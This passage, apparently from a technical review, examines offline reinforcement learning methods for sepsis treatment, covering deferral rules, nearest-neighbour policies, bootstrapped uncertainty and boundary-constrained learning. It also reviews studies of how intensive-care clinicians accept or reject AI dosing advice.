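The usual dose is the natural choice for a system that learns from clinicians. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, argue that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. But the system has to estimate the usual dose, and its estimate is least accurate when there are few similar patients. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, used a simulated grid world to test an older method that falls back on the clinician policy. The method's worst results were considerably worse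 when it had to estimate that policy than when it was given the policy. A system can avoid this estimate by leaving the decision to the clinician at the bedside.

A guideline can help with unfamiliar patients because it usually sets a target. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues note in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) that intensive-care physicians typically specify a blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. A system that displayed a target of 65 mm Hg instead of a dose would suit a patient who needs ten times the usual dose, even if the records contained no similar patient. That target would be wrong for some patients with brain injuries, who may need a higher pressure.

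### Counting similar patients

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar patient is to count similar patients in the records. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) counts a treatment as valid only if enough recorded cases within a set distance of the patient's state received it. The method learns a policy only for states with more than one valid treatment. If every similar patient in severe shock received a high vasopressor dose, that is the only valid treatment, and the method does not change usual care.

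Sharma and colleagues' method explicitly defers to the clinician unless at least $N_{\min}$ similar cases received a given treatment and did at least as well, on average, as all similar cases together. With $N_{\min}$ set to 50, it deferred more than 95 per cent of the time on the records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It was the only method they tested whose estimated value exceeded the clinicians'. A physician could review so few changes quickly, although most patients would get no advice.

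For a table of states, Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than clinicians the policy can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_b) \;\ge\; -\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{\min}}\log\frac{C}{\delta}}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average total reward, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $C$ is the number of combinations of state and treatment that reach the minimum count. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and 100 combinations reach the minimum count of 50. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula limits how much worse the policy can be than clinicians to 39, although the difference can never exceed 1. With numbers like these, the limit offers no practical assurance, even though it is tighter than those for earlier methods.

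Like other rules based on counts, the method does not protect against unmeasured severity. In the earlier example of hidden severity, withholding the drug passes both of Sharma and colleagues' tests, so the method would recommend it.

### The nearest 300 patients

The count must use a fixed distance. A search for the 300 most similar patients always finds 300, however different they are.

Peng and colleagues used such a search on the records of 15,415 MIMIC-III patients. Their system combines a kernel policy with a deep Q-network. The kernel policy finds the 300 recorded cases closest to the new patient, keeps the survivors, and recommends treatments in proportion to how often those survivors received them. The deep Q-network can recommend only treatments given to at least 1 per cent of the 300. A gate sets the weight of each based on the patient's age, SOFA score, several other measurements,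 and distance to the neighbours.

An invented example shows how the kernel policy could undertreat a severe patient. Of the 300 neighbours, 60 are equally ill, all received a vasopressor, and 24 survived. The other 240 are milder, none received the drug, and 228 survived. Of the 252 survivors, 90 per cent had no vasopressor, so the policy would withhold the drug with 90 per cent probability. The restriction on the deep network would not prevent this, because 80 per cent of the neighbours went without the drug.

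Peng and colleagues added a deep network to their neighbour-based method because an unusual patient's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to that patient. But their gate could make the recommendations for such patients worse, because it gives more weight to the deep network where the network has to extrapolate. A safer gate would refer these patients to a clinician.

The kernel policy chose neither drug about twice as often as clinicians did, and it very rarely chose a vasopressor. Peng and colleagues suggest that this happened because untreated patients were healthier and survived more often. The combined policy agreed with the kernel policy in 87 per cent of cases, though it recommended more high doses. Its estimated value was 5.03 or 5.72, depending on the calculation, against 3.76 for clinicians. So relying on similar past patients did not prevent a bias towards no treatment, although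 Peng and colleagues do not report how the bias varied with severity.

### When repeated models disagree

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* measures uncertainty by learning the Q-values 100 times. Each time, the algorithm draws patients at random from the training records, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. If a treatment's estimated value depends heavily on which patients are in the sample, the 100 estimates will differ widely.

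For each patient state, the system outputs a range of doses. It rejects every treatment whose value is significantly below that of the best one, accepts the rest, and marks treatments that never occur in that state as unobserved. In one state, the top choice was no vasopressor and 500 to 960 mL of fluid over four hours. Overall, the system rejected 69.9 per cent of the treatments clinicians had given.

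That figure probably overstates how much the records can show. The statistical test compares the 100 estimates for one treatment with the 100 for another, as if each estimate were a separate observation. Running 1,000 repeats instead of 100 would make smaller differences statistically significant without adding any patients.

The unobserved category offers better protection. The algorithm cannot recommend a drug in a state where clinicians never gave it, and the same limit should stop it from recommending that the drug be withheld in a state where every patient received it.

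This protection depends on how the algorithm groups patients into states. The paper warns that the algorithm assigns an unusual patient to the nearest state even if most of the patients in it are very different, so a patient in extreme shock could be assigned to a state where a zero dose counts as observed.

Agreement between repeats can also be misleading. Suppose one severely ill patient went without a vasopressor and left hospital alive. About 63 of the 100 samples will include that patient, and the zero dose will get the highest possible value in all 63 because each estimate comes from that one person.

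A network that extrapolates can be just as consistent across repeated samples. In the invented hospital, the additive network wrongly scored zero dose 4.5 points above the high dose for severe patients. If researchers retrained it on repeated samples, that gap would vary by only about 0.9 points, so almost every retrained network would rank zero dose first. The paper notes that repeated sampling cannot detect a bias in the records.

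### A boundary around familiar states

A series of common doses can lead to a patient condition that does not appear in the records. Clinicians may keep a patient on a low vasopressor dose for four hours and raise it if blood pressure does not recover. A policy that repeated the low dose for 24 hours could leave the patient in a condition that clinicians never allowed to develop. Penalties on rare doses may not prevent this, because each dose is common on its own.

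Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore limit the states as well as the doses. They first learn a boundary, which they call a guardian, around the combinations of state and dose in the records. It encloses the smallest region that leaves out no more than a chosen share of them. They also learn a model of how patients respond to treatment, and then search within that model for the policy that solves

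$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^\pi \le \bar c_g \;\text{ and }\; V_{c_j}^\pi \le \bar c_j$$

Here $V_r^\pi$ is the expected reward. The function $g$ equals 1 outside the boundary and 0 inside it, so $V_g^\pi$ is the expected number of steps outside, with later steps counting slightly less. The remaining limits concern medical safety. For sepsis, they discourage oxygen saturation below 92 per cent and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour, but none of them concerns blood pressure.

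Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough records, a policy meeting these limits keeps a treatment course inside the familiar region for a chosen number of steps with probability at least $1-\delta-\beta$. Here $\delta$ allows for errors in the boundary and $\beta$ for courses that leave the region. They also prove that the policy is safe and close to the best one the data support if the learned patient model is accurate and patients' responses vary smoothly with their measurements and doses.

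The guarantee is weaker in practice. The proof covers a boundary made from polynomials, whereas the experiment used a different, kernel-based method. The number of records required also looks too low. If the boundary may leave out a share $\alpha_c$ of the records, and $\alpha$ is the smaller share used in the theorem, the requirement is

$$N > \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the two shares differ by 0.01, 13 records would be enough to draw a reliable boundary around 13 measurements and two doses. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard limit on this kind of sampling error, would require about 15,000 records.

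More important for the sickest patients, the guarantee is an average over all patients. If $\beta$ is 5 per cent and only 2 per cent of patients are extremely ill, the guarantee could hold even if every extremely ill patient left the familiar region. Some will already be outside it when they arrive, and because the method has no option to defer, the policy must still choose a dose for them.

Yan and colleagues tested several algorithms with and without the guardian on 18,923 MIMIC-III stays. The table shows two of the algorithms. "Escalation" is how often the policy appropriately increased treatment when a patient deteriorated.

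| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Escalation | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% |
| Learned patient model with safety limits | 0.004% | 49.6% | Not available |
| Learned patient model with safety limits and guardian | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% |

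Without the guardian, the policy trained on the learned patient model almost never agreed with clinicians, and plots showed it reaching states far from any in the records. Adding the guardian raised agreement to 54.9 per cent. It also made conservative Q-learning escalate treatment more than twice as often, an encouraging sign that it may reduce under-dosing, although estimated mortality under that policy rose slightly.

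The fall in mortality from 6.32 to 1.38 per cent is much less convincing. Both figures are estimates, and the 6.32 per cent for clinicians is about half the 13 per cent who died in Raghu and colleagues' similar group. The reward also gives the sickest patients very little weight. It is 1 divided by the SOFA score, so an improvement from 3 to 2 is rewarded about 50 times as much as one from 18 to 17. Yan and colleagues do not report doses by SOFA score.

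### How clinicians use the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians each decided how to treat four recorded patients while thinking aloud. For three of the patients, they received advice from a version of the AI Clinician retrained on MIMIC-IV. The researchers picked cases in which its recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants chose the recommended treatment 42 per cent of the time when they saw the recommendation and 33 per cent when they did not.

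Twelve participants "negotiated" with the advice, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor. Seven ignored it throughout, three accepted it in full when they were uncertain and otherwise made their own decision, and two always followed at least part of it. Those who negotiated were less willing to accept surprising advice when the patient was deteriorating than when the patient looked stable, which offers the sickest patients some protection.

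*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested different forms of advice on 228 American critical-care physicians in late 2025. The physicians treated up to six complex cases on paper and received advice on all but one. Some saw a single recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

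| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the advice alone would have, and significantly better than physicians shown options to avoid. No form of advice led to significantly different results from no advice. This is evidence against offering a range of doses as a fallback. Some physicians who saw several options found them confusing, and one wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A list of doses to avoid can also do harm. When the list wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians who chose them fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

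Physicians often improved a poor recommendation by moving one step from it on the treatment grid. That works well on this grid, which has only three vasopressor levels (none, one drug, or several). On the usual five-level grid, one step up from zero is at most 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A physician who corrected a zero dose by one step would still badly undertreat a patient in severe shock, who may need more than 0.45.

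### Would they catch a dose that is far too low?

Physicians usually reject an unsafe recommendation if it is extreme. In a 2025 study, Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physician chose doses and then received a recommendation that the researchers had invented. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because they gave far too much or far too little of one or both drugs.

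Physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29 per cent of the safe ones. They would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92 per cent of the unsafe ones, leaving about 6 of 76 unchallenged. The nurse later argued for the unsafe advice, and two junior physicians changed their minds and accepted it.

Results on a real ward would probably be less favourable. The physicians had no time pressure and had committed to their own doses before seeing the advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which may have kept the physicians alert. If only one in 100 were unsafe, physicians would, at the same rates, stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one, and they might pay less attention as a result.

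Explanations may not help much. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 physicians in such a simulation. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look appreciably more at the explanations. The sample was too small to rule out a difference in how much they looked at the explanations.

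In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the system suggested a very low dose of 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which was a middle level on its grid. One clinician compared it to "sprinkling water on her", and another rejected it because the patient was probably losing fluid. Advice to reduce a vasopressor can be harder to judge. In one case, the system advised lowering a high dose, and the patient's original clinician and most of the senior physicians who saw the case without advice had chosen the same.

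A recommendation can also influence doctors who reject it. In the simulated ward, vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed on a computer for patients taken from records. Prescriptions varied less between doctors when the advice was below the usual dose. The low advice may have brought their doses closer together, although doses also have less room to vary near zero.

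These experiments do not show how often clinicians would catch a vasopressor dose that is too low for a patient in severe shock. Researchers could test this in the simulated ward by recommending zero, half or three-quarters of the dose that each physician had just chosen. A recommendation of zero would probably alarm most physicians, but they might accept three-quarters as a reasonable adjustment. If they accepted the same proportional cut every four hours, a dose of 0.5 would fall below 0.1 within a day.
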